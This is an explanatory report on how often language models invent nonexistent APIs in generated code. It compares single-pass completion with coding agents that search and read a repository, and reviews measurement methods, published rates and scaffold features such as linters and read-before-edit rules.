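# Do coding agents that explore the codebase hallucinate fewer APIs than single-pass completion?

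## What is a hallucinated API, and which two ways of writing code are being compared?

A large language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Programmers now use such models to write much of their code. Code in one file usually calls functions in other files, and most projects also depend on libraries, which are packages of code that other people publish and maintain. The application programming interface (API) of a file or library is the set of names through which other code can use it, such as the functions it defines and the parameters they accept. A call to a name outside that set fails when it runs, even if the name looks sensible.

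A hallucinated API is a package, function, class, method, attribute or parameter that generated code uses but that does not exist in the environment where the code must run. This report compares how often such names appear in code from single-pass completion and from exploring agents. In single-pass completion, the model receives one prompt and returns code, with no tools and no second attempt. An exploring agent is a model running in a loop that chooses which searches to run and which files to read before and between edits. The agent may invent fewer names because it can open the file where a function is defined. Testing this requires defining what counts as an invented name and accounting for other differences between the two methods.

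### Kinds of hallucinated API

Researchers often use "hallucination" more loosely. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) includes a program that runs a different sorting algorithm from the one the user asked for. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) more narrowly defines a hallucination as code that would work if its made-up functions or arguments existed. *Hallucination Inspector* (Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues, 2026) counts only symbols that are absent from the API's documentation.

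The definition used here is close to that last one, except that the test is the running environment rather than the documentation. The two can differ. Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) note in *LibEvoBench*, a benchmark of what models know about different versions of Python libraries, that `torch.Size` was part of the machine-learning library PyTorch from its earliest releases but entered the official documentation only in July 2024. A checker that used only the documentation would have flagged correct uses of it for years.

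The largest thing a model can invent is a whole package. A phantom package is one that code imports or installs but that is in no registry. Registries are public catalogues, such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, from which installers download code. *PackMonitor* (2026) also counts packages from an incompatible ecosystem, which would include a real JavaScript package requested in a Python project. Phantom packages carry a risk that other invented names do not, because a wrong package name becomes an installation request, as *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) points out. An attacker who notices that models keep producing the same name can register it and publish malicious code under it, which security researchers call slopsquatting.

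A model can also call a function that doesn't exist in a real package. Gao and colleagues give the example `np.linear_regression(X, y)`, but NumPy has no such function. A less obvious case is calling a real method on the wrong kind of object. In an example from Tileria and colleagues, a model had to update old Android audio code and called `setStreamType` on a new builder object, although the method belongs to an older class. The same snippet used a constant, `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, that exists nowhere. Both are hallucinated APIs, and both stop the code from compiling. `setStreamType` counts because a method has to exist on the class that receives the call.

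All of these are library symbols, names defined in an external package that the repository depends on. A project symbol is a name defined inside the repository being edited, and models invent those too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, describe a project with a function called `generate_default_observer_schema_dict()`. The model PanGu-α instead called `generate_default_schema()`, a plausible shorter name that the project did not define.

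Models can also invent parameters. Another model in the study by Zhang and colleagues wrote `datetime.timedelta(year=1)`. `timedelta` is part of Python's standard library and accepts `days` and `weeks`, but not `year`. Some Python functions accept arbitrary named arguments, which complicates counting such errors because a parameter missing from the published signature may still be valid.

The last kind is a name that is valid only in another version of the library. For example, `torch.compile()` works in current PyTorch but fails in any release before 2.0. Cipollone and colleagues call such a name anachronistic and distinguish it from a name that never existed in any version they tracked. Both count as hallucinated APIs here because both fail in a project pinned to the older release. They may well need different remedies, though. A web search would confirm that `torch.compile()` exists, and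 only checking the version installed in the project would show the problem.

### Errors that use only real names

Much wrong code contains no hallucinated API. One function that Zhang and colleagues examined was supposed to respect a given time zone but ignored it. Another created a security hole by reading a configuration file with `yaml.load`, where the original code used `safe_load`. Both are real functions. Tileria and colleagues call a valid but unsuitable API element "API misuse" and don't count it as a hallucination. Cipollone and colleagues have a similar category for a function that exists in the right version but is not the one the task needed.

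A static check examines code without running it to see whether names resolve, so it can find a hallucinated API but not a logic error such as a forgotten time zone. Either error can make a test fail, and the failure usually looks the same. Tests can also miss an invented name, because Python looks up most names only when it reaches the line, so a call on a branch that no test exercises raises no error. Many comparisons of coding agents report a resolve rate, the share of tasks whose final patch passes the benchmark's tests. An agent with a higher resolve rate than single-pass completion may have invented fewer names or understood the bug better, and the rate alone can't show which.

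### Why a model writes a name that does not exist

A language model produces code in small pieces, each time picking a continuation that is likely given its training text and the code so far. Names in code follow conventions, so a well-formed name can be a likely continuation even if no one has defined it. For example, `year` looks as plausible after `timedelta(` as `weeks` does, but only `weeks` is a real argument. Ordinary generation doesn't include a step that checks whether a name exists. Gao and colleagues add that many evaluation schemes reward answering over abstaining, which encourages guessing.

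Models hallucinate project symbols because they lack information about them. Companies keep most of their repositories private, so the names inside them were never in the training data, and a model that hasn't seen the file can only guess what a function is called. This is common. Zhang and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 popular Java and Python projects in which more than 70% of functions depended on something defined outside themselves.

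Models have often seen the right name for a library symbol in training, along with several wrong ones, because training data mix code written for many releases of the same library. Cipollone and colleagues point out that nothing in training keeps the releases apart. Libraries also keep changing after training ends. For *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 changes to Python libraries, made after most of the tested models were trained, and put a description of each change into the prompt. Even when the full documentation was added, the models sometimes used the old call or made one up. Most of the models were small or several generations old, and the study mainly measured whether the code adopted the change and whether it ran, rather than how many names were invented. Still, the result suggests that models don't always use the right information when it is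 in the prompt.

### Who chooses the context

A model's context is the text available to it when it writes. Ways of writing code differ in who decides what goes into the context, and single-pass completion and the exploring agent are at opposite ends of that scale.

In plain single-pass completion, the user or the editing program that assembles the prompt chooses what goes into it. The prompt may contain very little. In Zhang and colleagues' baseline condition, it contained only a function's signature and a description of what the function should do.

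Full-context prompting is single-pass completion with all the relevant repository files placed in the prompt. Hong, Ascoli and Choi (2026) test this approach in *ReCUBE*, a benchmark scored by passed tests. They remove the working code from one file in a real repository and ask a model to rebuild it from the remaining source files, the dependency list and the documentation. Their prompts average 71,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) and reach 111,000. Two years earlier, Zhang and colleagues had called it impractical to include a whole project, citing limits of 8,000 or 12,000 tokens. The relevant files still have to be selected, however. Hong and colleagues did part of this selection by hand, dividing the repositories into self-contained groups of files before the model saw anything.

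In retrieval, a program rather than the model selects code or documentation and adds it to the prompt. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic form in two steps. A retriever *R* takes the task description *q* and returns a context *C* = *R*(*q*). The language model *G* then generates the code *y* = *G*(*q*, *C*). Zhang and colleagues used a simple retriever of this kind. Before the model wrote any code, the retriever split every source file into overlapping windows of 20 lines, compared the words in each window with the words in the task description, and passed the ten closest matches to the model.

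An exploring agent chooses its own context and can revise that choice. The model issues a command, such as a search for a word. The scaffold, the program around the model, runs the command and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step with that result in its context. The recorded sequence of actions and responses is called the trajectory. In ReCUBE's agent condition, the files that would otherwise have filled the prompt were on a disk, and the model had to find what it needed with ordinary shell commands. Tao and colleagues also describe intermediate designs that retrieve repeatedly while writing the code, and they classify systems as non-agent, partially agentic or fully autonomous.

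An agent usually differs from single-pass completion in more ways than choosing what to read. It uses more computation, gets several attempts, and in many set-ups receives execution feedback, meaning the error messages and test results from running the code. Comparing the two directly doesn't separate the effects of these differences. Full-context prompting and retrieval are useful partly as controls. If either one removes as many invented names as the agent does, the gain came from the context rather than the exploring.

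### One call, written two ways

The following example is an illustration and comes from no experiment. A repository has a file `app/settings.py`, which contains this function:

```python
def read_settings(path):
    ...
```

A programmer asks a model to make the server load its configuration when it starts. The change belongs in `app/server.py`, which already imports the `settings` module but has never used this function. In single-pass completion the prompt holds the request and `server.py`, and the model writes:

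```python
config = settings.load_config(path)
```

The line is well-formed, and `load_config` is a common name for such a function. But no function by that name exists in this repository, so it is a hallucinated API, specifically a missing project symbol.

An exploring agent with the same model might begin with the same guess and search for it with `grep`, a standard command that finds text in files. The search for `load_config` returns nothing. The agent then searches `app/settings.py` for function definitions, finds `read_settings(path)`, opens the file to see what the function returns, and writes:

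```python
config = settings.read_settings(path)
```

Full-context prompting would have included `settings.py` in the prompt from the start. Retrieval might have missed it. The request is about loading a configuration, but the function is named for reading settings, so a retriever that matches words could rank other passages higher.

An agent can also reach the right call without reading the codebase first. Suppose it writes `load_config` without searching and then starts the server. Python stops with an `AttributeError` that names the missing function, and the agent looks for the real one. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a call to a nonexistent API as a false assumption about the environment, which a check against the real environment would catch at once. That is true of this line, provided something runs it. Once the agent corrects the call,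 its final code is identical to that of the agent that searched first, and only the trajectory shows that the correction came from an error message.

### Whether looking helps, and whether the agent looks

An agent with a search tool may not use it. In the example, it could write `load_config` and finish without running anything, with the same result as single-pass completion. Cipollone and colleagues expect this to be common. They argue that even inside an agent, a model looks up documentation only when it recognizes a gap in its knowledge, so a model unaware of a change in a library has no cue to check. They tested models without tools, so they did not test this claim about agents. They are also mainly concerned with a particular kind of failure, in which the model falls back on a familiar function that still exists and runs. A name that does not exist produces an error if the line runs.

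Their argument does show that two questions are in play, and a little arithmetic keeps them apart. Let *p* be the share of calls for which the agent looks up the definition before writing. Let *a* be the rate of hallucinated APIs among those calls and *b* the rate among the rest. Before any later repair, the agent's overall rate is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

If *p* is small, the agent will do little better than single-pass completion even if looking is almost perfectly effective, with *a* near zero. Comparing *a* with *b* in ordinary trajectories does not settle whether looking helps, because the agent decides when to look. The calls it leaves unchecked may be mostly common ones that it would have got right anyway, which would make looking appear less useful than it is. To find out whether looking helps, an experimenter has to require the lookup in some runs and prevent it in others. Ordinary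 trajectories can still show whether agents look when the choice is left to them.

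## How often do models hallucinate APIs in one pass, and how is that counted?

The baseline for an exploring agent is the rate at which the same model hallucinates APIs in one pass, and published estimates of that rate run from under 4% to over 85%. Some of the spread is real, because models hallucinate less often with popular packages than with one company's private code. The rest comes from how researchers count hallucinations. They can look names up in a registry, resolve them with a static check, run the code and collect the exceptions, have a person judge the code, or compare it with a reference answer. Each method misses some invented names, and most also flag some real names as invented.

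### Looking packages up in a registry

Phantom packages are the simplest to count, because registries publish their package names. Researchers collect the package names in a model's output and count those the registry does not list. Collecting the names is the hard part, because a Python `import` statement names a module, which may have a different name from the package that contains it. For example, `import cv2` loads an image-processing module from the package `opencv-python`, so searching the registry for `cv2` checks the wrong name.

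For this reason, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, did not parse import statements. They took package names from installation commands such as `pip install`, which appeared in 7% of the output, and asked the model when there were none. One prompt asked which packages its code needed, and another asked which packages would help with the original task. Most of the names they counted therefore came from a model's answers to these prompts, not from its code. A model could write a correct import and still name the wrong package when asked.

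Aleksandr Churilov's *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* parsed the imports, but early versions of the paper counted many correct ones as nonexistent packages. The corrected version removes these from the count, along with packages that already existed and names that no registry would accept. Every model's rate fell by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the count dropped from 1,394 to 1,098, and 189 of the deleted entries were correct imports.

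Standard library modules can also inflate the hallucination rate, since they come with Python and need no package. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average Python rate across eight models of 24.7% with these modules removed and 32.3% with them left in. Churilov's candidate names included no standard library modules, so the size of this error depends on how a study extracts names.

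The count also depends on the date of the lookup. Spracklen and colleagues used registry lists from January 2024, so any hallucinated name that someone had registered by then counted as real. They call their rates a lower bound for that reason. Churilov instead compared each package's creation date with when the model wrote its name. Of 2,282 names that did not exist when the models produced them, 25 were registered within about six months. A lookup also can't show whether an existing package suits the task or contains the function that the code calls.

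### Resolving names with a static check

Functions, methods and parameters need a finer check. Type checkers such as Pyright and Mypy read the code together with the definitions of the libraries it uses. In the earlier example, `settings.load_config(path)`, a type checker finds the module `settings` and reports that it doesn't define `load_config`, even if no test reaches that line. For a method call on an object, the checker must work out the object's type, and if it can't, it usually reports nothing.

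An object's type is often hard to work out in Python. Pandas, a library for tables of data, lets code read a column as an attribute, so `df.price` is valid only if the data has a column called `price`, and no definition file records whether it does. Miranda-Pena and colleagues describe a related problem, in which the same operation on a table returns one type of object for a single column and another for two. A checker that loses track of the type will miss an invented method on the result.

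Incomplete definitions cause checkers to flag real APIs and miss invented ones. Miranda-Pena and colleagues built a checker from library documentation. It flagged `tf.int32`, a real constant in the machine-learning library TensorFlow, because the documentation strings did not define it. It missed `punctuation_pattern`, an invented parameter in a call to the real class `CountVectorizer`, because the code had imported the class directly and the checker recognized library calls only when they began with the library's name.

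A real name in the wrong place passes any static check of this kind.

### Running the code and collecting exceptions

Python raises a different exception for each kind of missing name. A failed import gives an `ImportError` or its subtype `ModuleNotFoundError`. A function or method missing from a module or object gives an `AttributeError`, an undefined plain name gives a `NameError`, and an unknown parameter gives a `TypeError`. Counting exceptions also catches names from the wrong release. Miranda-Pena and colleagues give the example of `tf.Session()` in current TensorFlow.

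This method misses invented names on lines that never run. It can also miss an invented name that comes after another bad call, because Python normally stops at the first uncaught exception. Some programs also catch a failed import and continue with a substitute, which would hide a nonexistent package.

The same exceptions can come from code in which every name is real. If a function returns nothing because of a logic error, calling a real method on the result raises an `AttributeError`. Adding a number to text raises a `TypeError`. Miranda-Pena and colleagues nevertheless classed four types of exception as hallucinations (attribute, import, type and module-not-found errors), then inspected 200 such failures from each of three benchmarks by hand. They traced 36.9% of the failures on Odex and 34.1% on BigCodeBench to ambiguous prompts. In a common case, the prompt used the word "dataset",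 the model wrote code for a table, and the test passed in an array. Ambiguity caused only 1.1% of the failures on DS-1000, whose prompts are longer. Mistakes in the tests caused another 2.8% to 6.5%, depending on the benchmark.

### Human labels, model labels and reference answers

Human labellers can follow code that a type checker can't analyse, and can notice when a real function does the wrong thing. But labelling is slow, and the number of hallucinations counted depends on what the labellers look for. The hand-developed taxonomy in *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024), for example, gives a prominent place to code that conflicts with the user's requirements, which may contain no invented names. Trained labellers also disagree somewhat. Two people each labelled the same part of the sample that Miranda-Pena and colleagues inspected, and their agreement averaged 0.79 on Cohen's kappa,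 where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Using a model as the judge takes less work but is much less reliable. Miranda-Pena and colleagues used OpenAI's o3-mini to judge whether each piece of code would execute. It detected between 2% and 78% of the hallucinations, depending on the benchmark and the model that wrote the code. Spracklen and colleagues gave four models an easier task, judging whether a given name was a valid Python package. Three classified names from their own output correctly more than 75% of the time. The fourth, CodeLlama, classified most names as valid whether they were or not.

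Another approach is to take working code, hide one call, ask the model to fill it in, and count any answer that differs from the original as an error. This catches every invented name, provided the original call was valid. But it also counts real functions as errors if the programmer did not use them, including ones that would have worked.

### Rates for phantom packages

In their package study, published at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues counted invented package names rather than passed tests. They had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. Half of the prompts were questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 440,445 (19.7%) were in no registry. The average rate of invented names was at least 5.2% for the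 commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, and 21.7% for the open ones. In Python, the rates ranged from 3.59% for GPT-4 Turbo to 26.12% for the smallest CodeLlama model, whose rate in JavaScript was 35.71%.

Hallucination rates depend heavily on the test set-up. Spracklen and colleagues measured 5.76% for GPT-3.5 and 4.05% for GPT-4, while an earlier test by Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, found 24.2% and 22.2%.

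To check whether the same names recur, they took 500 prompts that had produced a nonexistent package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same invented name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. The names that never returned look like chance results of sampling, while those that always returned look like something the model has learned. An agent is therefore unlikely to remove these persistent errors by trying again unless it also gets new information, such as a search result or an error message.

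Spracklen and colleagues suggest that the invented package is often the model's most probable choice. When they restricted four models to more probable tokens, the rate of invented packages rose slightly instead of falling. This evidence is indirect because they did not report the probabilities of the names themselves. The 2026 comparison of defenses included a more direct test, in which models took the most probable token at every step. The average Python rate fell only from 24.7% to 19.3%. A model can thus invent a package even when its output probabilities don't indicate uncertainty, which matters if an agent is supposed to look things up only when it is unsure.

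For newer models, Churilov ran the same prompts in April 2026, with one response per prompt:

| Model | Phantom packages, % of package mentions | Responses with at least one, % |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 2.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 2.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 3.39 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 2.15 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in the other. It declined or returned no usable code for 31.51% of the prompts, and a response without code can't contain a phantom package. A comparison between an agent and single-pass completion could be misleading for the same reason if one of them wrote less code.

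Churilov concludes that these models are about level with the commercial models of 2024. The open-weight model in the group, DeepSeek V3.2, is no longer an outlier. The comparison over time is inexact, though, because Churilov read package names from the code and installation commands, while Spracklen and colleagues got most of theirs by asking the model. The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would lower their hallucination rates. The result does not extend to small models. In the 2026 comparison of defenses, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) named 100,896 packages, 48,330 of which did not exist.

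Low hallucination rates make it harder to show that exploration helps. Distinguishing a 4% rate from a 2% rate takes about 1,100 package names from each method, assuming a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The number would be higher if mistakes cluster within tasks, as they probably do. A benchmark with a few hundred tasks could easily miss a halving of the rate.

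### Rates for library symbols

The April 2026 static-analysis study by Miranda-Pena and colleagues covers functions, methods and parameters as well as packages. Six models answered Python problems that required libraries, and the researchers recorded passed tests and exceptions. The table below concerns the exceptions. For each benchmark, it gives the share of errors that the study classed as hallucinations and the share of those hallucinations that Pyright flagged.

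| Model | DS-1000: share of errors, % | Flagged, % | Odex: share of errors, % | Flagged, % | BigCodeBench: share of errors, % | Flagged, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 | 9.1 | 85 | 20.4 | 26 | 30.1 | 24 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.7 | 75 | 15.8 | 64 | 35.7 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 84 | 13.7 | 71 | 36.6 | 24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 22.3 | 39 | 23.8 | 31 | 44.9 | 44 |
| Granite 3B | 17.2 | 52 | 24.0 | 36 | 43.9 | 36 |
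| Qwen3 8B | 25.4 | 42 | 31.3 | 30 | 31.8 | 27 |

The study's abstract says that models used nonexistent library features in "8.1-40% of responses". Those percentages appear to be shares of errors, not of responses, since 8.1% is the share of GPT-4's errors on DS-1000 that were of this kind. The study gives shares of all responses only for the three small models, and these range from 5.4% to 22.2%. For the larger models, the share can be roughly estimated on BigCodeBench. About 20% of GPT-4's responses failed to execute, and 36.6% of its errors were of the relevant types, so the estimate is 7% or 8% of all responses. The same calculation gives about 6% for Claude 3 and 8% for GPT-3.5. It reproduces the published figures for the small models on this benchmark, but not on the other two.

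Pyright flagged the largest share of hallucinations, 75% to 85%, in the larger models' DS-1000 code. But a checker can flag faulty code for an unrelated reason. In the hand-inspected sample, Pyright or Mypy flagged 56.7% of the DS-1000 cases and identified the actual problem in only 37.6%. On BigCodeBench the two figures were 23% and 10%, and on Odex they were 19% and 4%. A study that relied on either tool alone could badly undercount hallucinations.

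Miranda-Pena and colleagues also judged that static methods could plausibly catch at most 77% of the sampled cases for DS-1000, 70.5% for Odex and 48.5% for BigCodeBench. Most of the possible improvement would come from tracking types and data flow more closely. The ceiling for invented names alone is probably higher, because the sample includes exceptions caused by vague prompts and faulty tests, where there may be no invented name to find.

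### Rates for project symbols

Reading the repository ought to help most with a project's own symbols, but there is less evidence on these. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mitigating API Hallucination in Code Generated by LLMs*, ran a preliminary study before presenting MARIN, a method for restricting a model to the names its project allows. They collected 200 code snippets from an internal Huawei project, half needing a call to an outside library and half a call to the project's own code. Four models completed the snippets with no further context. On average, Chen and colleagues counted 12.75% of the library calls and 85.25% of the project-specific calls as hallucinated.

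The direction of this gap is plausible because the models had presumably never seen the internal Huawei code. Chen and colleagues also used small models that are now old: two versions each of CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder, dating from 2023 or early 2024, with between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters. The larger versions did only slightly better.

The 85.25% figure probably overstates how many of the names did not exist. Chen and colleagues include the misuse of real APIs in their definition of hallucination, and they don't explain how they decided whether a call was hallucinated. In their later experiments, on a benchmark of 416 calls from open-source Java projects, the hallucination rate and the share of answers with the correct name add up to between 100% and 103% for every model working without extra context. That is what one would expect if nearly every answer that differed from the original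 call counted as a hallucination. In one of their examples, the correct call is `willReact()`, but the same class also defines `setReact()`, so a model that wrote `setReact()` would be wrong without having invented a method.

It is safer to treat 85.25% as a rough upper limit on how often the models invented project symbols under these conditions. The same caution applies to another result from the preliminary study. When Chen and colleagues added a list of valid APIs to the prompt, the average rate for project-specific calls was still 44%, but the models may have ignored the list or picked the wrong entry from it.

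Hallucination rates were somewhat lower on the Java benchmark than on the Huawei project. Six models with up to 34 billion parameters averaged 69.67% when the missing call came early in a function and 66.74% when it came later, which gave the model more code to work from. The benchmark's projects were public, but Chen and colleagues chose ones created from mid-2023 onwards so that many models would not have seen them in training.

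None of these studies measured how often a 2026 model hallucinates project symbols. Churilov tested 2026 models only on packages, Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested library use, and Chen and colleagues used older models. Newer models may be better at inferring a project's naming conventions from the code around a call. But they still have to guess private names, so the single-pass rate on a bare prompt will probably stay well above the 4% or 5% measured for packages.

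## How does an exploring agent avoid or repair a hallucinated API?

An exploring agent has three ways to get an API name right besides guessing it. It can read the definition before writing the call, a static check can flag the call when the agent edits the file, or the agent can run the code and use the error message to correct the call. Single-pass completion has none of these. How well these methods work depends heavily on the scaffold, which determines what the agent can search, how much of a file it gets back and whether anything checks its edits.

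### The loop in SWE-agent

SWE-agent is now mainly of historical interest, but its designers documented every part of it, and later agents keep the same basic loop. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model works better with commands designed for it than with an ordinary Linux shell. They tested the agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects, in which the agent must change the repository so that the project's tests pass. With GPT-4 Turbo, it solved 12.5% of the issues, against 3.8% for the best earlier retrieval system. These resolve rates don't measure how often the agent invented names.

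At each step, the model writes a short passage of reasoning and then one command, a pattern called ReAct. The run ends when the agent issues the `submit` command or has spent its $4 budget.

SWE-agent has three search commands. `find_file` looks for a file by name, `search_dir` looks for a string in every file in a directory, and `search_file` looks for it in one file. A directory search returns only file names and the number of matches in each, so the agent still has to open the file to see how a function is defined. If a search has more than 50 matches, the scaffold returns none of them and suggests a more specific query.

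The `open` command shows 100 lines of a file at a time, with line numbers and a count of the lines above and below. The agent can scroll or jump to another line. The 100-line limit matters for hallucinated APIs because the agent can open the right file without seeing the name of the method it needs. In a 3,000-line file, a class may define that method far outside the window.

However, showing the whole file did not help. Yang and colleagues tested different interfaces on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. Agents resolved 18.0% of tasks when the file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, 14.3% when it showed 30 lines and 12.7% when it showed the whole file. They resolved 12.0% with a search tool that displayed matches one at a time, compared with 15.7% with no special search commands. Agents using that tool tended to step through every match, sometimes until they ran out of money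 or context.

The scaffold also keeps only the last five outputs in full and shortens each older one to a single line. If the agent reads a definition and then takes six more steps before writing the call, the definition is no longer in its context, and the model can rely only on its own earlier reasoning and commands. Keeping the full history would avoid this, but it lowered the resolve rate to 15.0%.

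To change a file, the agent names a range of lines and supplies the replacement text, as in `edit 404:407`. The viewer then shows the result.

The agent often ran code before it explored anything. The most common opening among the solved tasks (156 times) was to write a script in a new file and run it, usually to reproduce the reported bug. From the fifth step on, the two most common actions were editing and running Python. The agent also searched then, usually in response to the script's output. It therefore combined reading with execution feedback from the start.

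### Which invented names the linter catches

After every edit, SWE-agent ran flake8 on the edited file. Flake8 is a Python linter, a program that checks source code for likely mistakes without running it. SWE-agent used it to look for eight kinds of error. Two of them concern undefined names (codes F821 and F822). The others are a repeated argument in a function definition, three indentation errors, invalid syntax and an unreadable file. If flake8 reported any of these, the scaffold undid the edit and returned the error, the edited lines and the original lines to the agent, with an instruction to try again.

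Yang and colleagues show one such rejection from pvlib, a library for modelling solar power. The agent had removed the parameter `orientation_strategy` from the first line of a function while the rest of the function still used it. Flake8 reported an undefined name, and the scaffold restored the parameter. The agent had deleted the definition of a real name rather than invented one. If it meant to remove the parameter, it would have had to remove every use first or make all the changes in one edit.

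The check for undefined names covers very few hallucinated APIs, because flake8 reads one file at a time and doesn't open the modules that the file imports. Here is how it would treat some faulty lines in the `server.py` example from earlier:

| Line in the edit | What is wrong | Does flake8 report it? |
|---|---|---|
| `load_config(path)` | No such function, and nothing imports it | Yes |
| `settings.load_config(path)` | The module has no such function | No |
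| `from app.settings import load_config` | The module has no such function | No |
| `import settings_loader` | No such package | No |
| `settings.read_settings(path, strict=True)` | The function has no such parameter | No |

SWE-agent's linter counts an import statement as a definition, even if the import would fail. Since code normally uses imports to access other files and libraries, the linter would miss most invented project and library symbols.

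The resolve rate fell from 18.0% to 15.0% without the linter. It was 10.3% with no edit command, when the agent had to change files through the shell. The three-point drop from removing the linter is nine tasks out of 300, about one standard error if one treats the two runs as independent samples. Yang and colleagues attribute the linter's benefit mostly to catching syntax errors such as bad indentation, which could lead an agent to edit the same lines repeatedly. The ablation therefore provides very little evidence about invented names, even though the linter checks for some of them.

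Rejecting a faulty edit also doesn't guarantee a good one, because an agent that learns a name is undefined still has to find the right name. GPT-4 Turbo made at least one failed edit in 51.7% of the runs on the full benchmark. An attempted edit had a 90.5% chance of eventually succeeding, but that chance dropped to 57.2% after one failure. Success here meant only that the edit went through.

### What current scaffolds do instead

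Some newer scaffolds have dropped the special commands. To compare models with the same tools, SWE-bench's "Bash Only" leaderboard runs every model in mini-SWE-agent, which provides only a shell. The agent searches with `grep`, prints files with `cat` and edits them with shell commands. No linter runs unless the agent runs one. A plain shell was a serious handicap in 2024, when GPT-4 Turbo solved 11.0% of the SWE-bench Lite tasks with one and 18.0% with SWE-agent's interface.

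Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has separate tools for reading and editing, but on macOS and Linux the model searches by default with `find` and `grep` in the shell. Checks on new code are up to the user. In its guide, Anthropic suggests adding a hook, which is a script that runs automatically at a fixed point, for example to run a linter after every edit. For typed languages, it recommends a plugin that helps the model find definitions and reports errors after each edit.

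Tools of that kind usually rely on a language server, the program that lets a code editor jump to a definition or underline a mistake. Unlike flake8, a language server can follow an import into another file, so it can report that `settings` has no function called `load_config`. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent with six tools that look up symbols through language servers. The agent has to request each lookup, though, so it may not check `load_config` if it hasn't identified the name as suspect.

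*openJiuwen* (2026) describes a scaffold that also sends the server's error reports to the model automatically after relevant changes. It ranks the reports, removes duplicates, and limits their number per file and in total. This seems better suited to catching invented names because the scaffold sends reports even when the model shows no uncertainty. It can still miss some, because a language server can't always determine an object's type, as in the earlier Pandas example, and the limits could exclude the relevant report.

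A checker also needs the project's outside libraries installed. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) ran nine free analysis tools on pull requests (proposed changes to a project) that contained planted defects. The Python checker Pylint reported imports from outside libraries as unresolved because the libraries weren't installed. A scaffold that rejected edits on that basis would have blocked correct code, and the agent might then have replaced a real library symbol with something else.

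A language server can also give an incomplete answer without warning. *Does a Language Server Save Tokens for Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that a server that has not finished indexing a project may list only some of the places that use a function. An agent that renames the function using that list would leave calls to a name that no longer exists. In the same study, agents tried to fix six real bugs, and their fixes were checked with the projects' tests. None of the failures came from a missed call, but each bug involved only one file, so the experiment could not have revealed this problem.

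### The rule that an agent must read a file before editing it

Some scaffolds require the model to do some of this reading. Before version 2.1.208, Claude Code refused any edit to a file that the model had not read in the current conversation. According to Anthropic's tools reference page, the rule still applies in full to Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models. Newer models can edit an unread file if they could have read it without asking the user for permission.

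The rule's definition of reading is fairly loose. A truncated view from the read tool does not count, but running `head` or `grep` on a single file does, so a model could satisfy the rule after seeing one matching line.

The rule's more important limit is that it covers the file the agent edits, not the files that define the functions it calls. In the earlier example, the agent would have to read `server.py` before adding a line to it, but that file contains the module's name and no hint of `read_settings`. The agent could follow the rule and still write `settings.load_config(path)` without opening `settings.py`. Library symbols have the same problem, because they are defined in installed packages that the agent normally has no reason to edit.

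The rule does help with names defined in the edited file, such as the other methods of a class. It also keeps the agent from replacing text that it only imagines is there. Claude Code also guards against this by rejecting an edit unless the text to be replaced appears in the file exactly as the model wrote it. Neither safeguard checks the replacement text. To prevent hallucinated APIs, a rule would have to require the agent to have seen the definition of every function in the new code that is unfamiliar to the model, and it would be hard for a scaffold to identify those functions.

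### Does the choice of search tool matter?

An agent must find a definition before it can read it, and `grep` finds only text that matches the search term. The main alternative is to search with embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from passages of text so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. A search for "load the configuration" could then find a function named `read_settings`, even though they share no words.

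*Embeddings vs. Grep* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether this makes a difference to an agent. The researchers ran mini-SWE-agent, with the same Qwen model throughout, on 96 tasks from nine Python repositories, allowing at most 30 steps per task. In one condition, the agent had an ordinary shell, including `grep`. In the others, the researchers blocked `grep`, `find` and similar commands and gave the agent a single search tool, which used a keyword index, an embedding index, or a router that picked one of the two for each query.

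Xue and colleagues measured whether the agent edited the same files as the developers who made the real change. They did not run tests or count invented API names.

| Search tool | Edited exactly the right files, % | Edited at least one right file, % |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shell with `grep` | 13.5 | 57.3 |
| Keyword index | 16.7 | 60.4 |
| Embedding index | 14.6 | 61.5 |
| Router | 17.7 | 62.5 |

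None of the differences was statistically significant. With only 96 tasks, the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points, so it doesn't show that the tools are equally good. Changing the model had a much larger effect. On a subset of 30 tasks, the share with exactly the right files ranged from 3.3% to 30.0% across three models, one of which ran both with and without its reasoning phase. In the runs that missed most of the right files, the agent typically settled on a wrong file early and kept editing it, which a better search tool might not fix.

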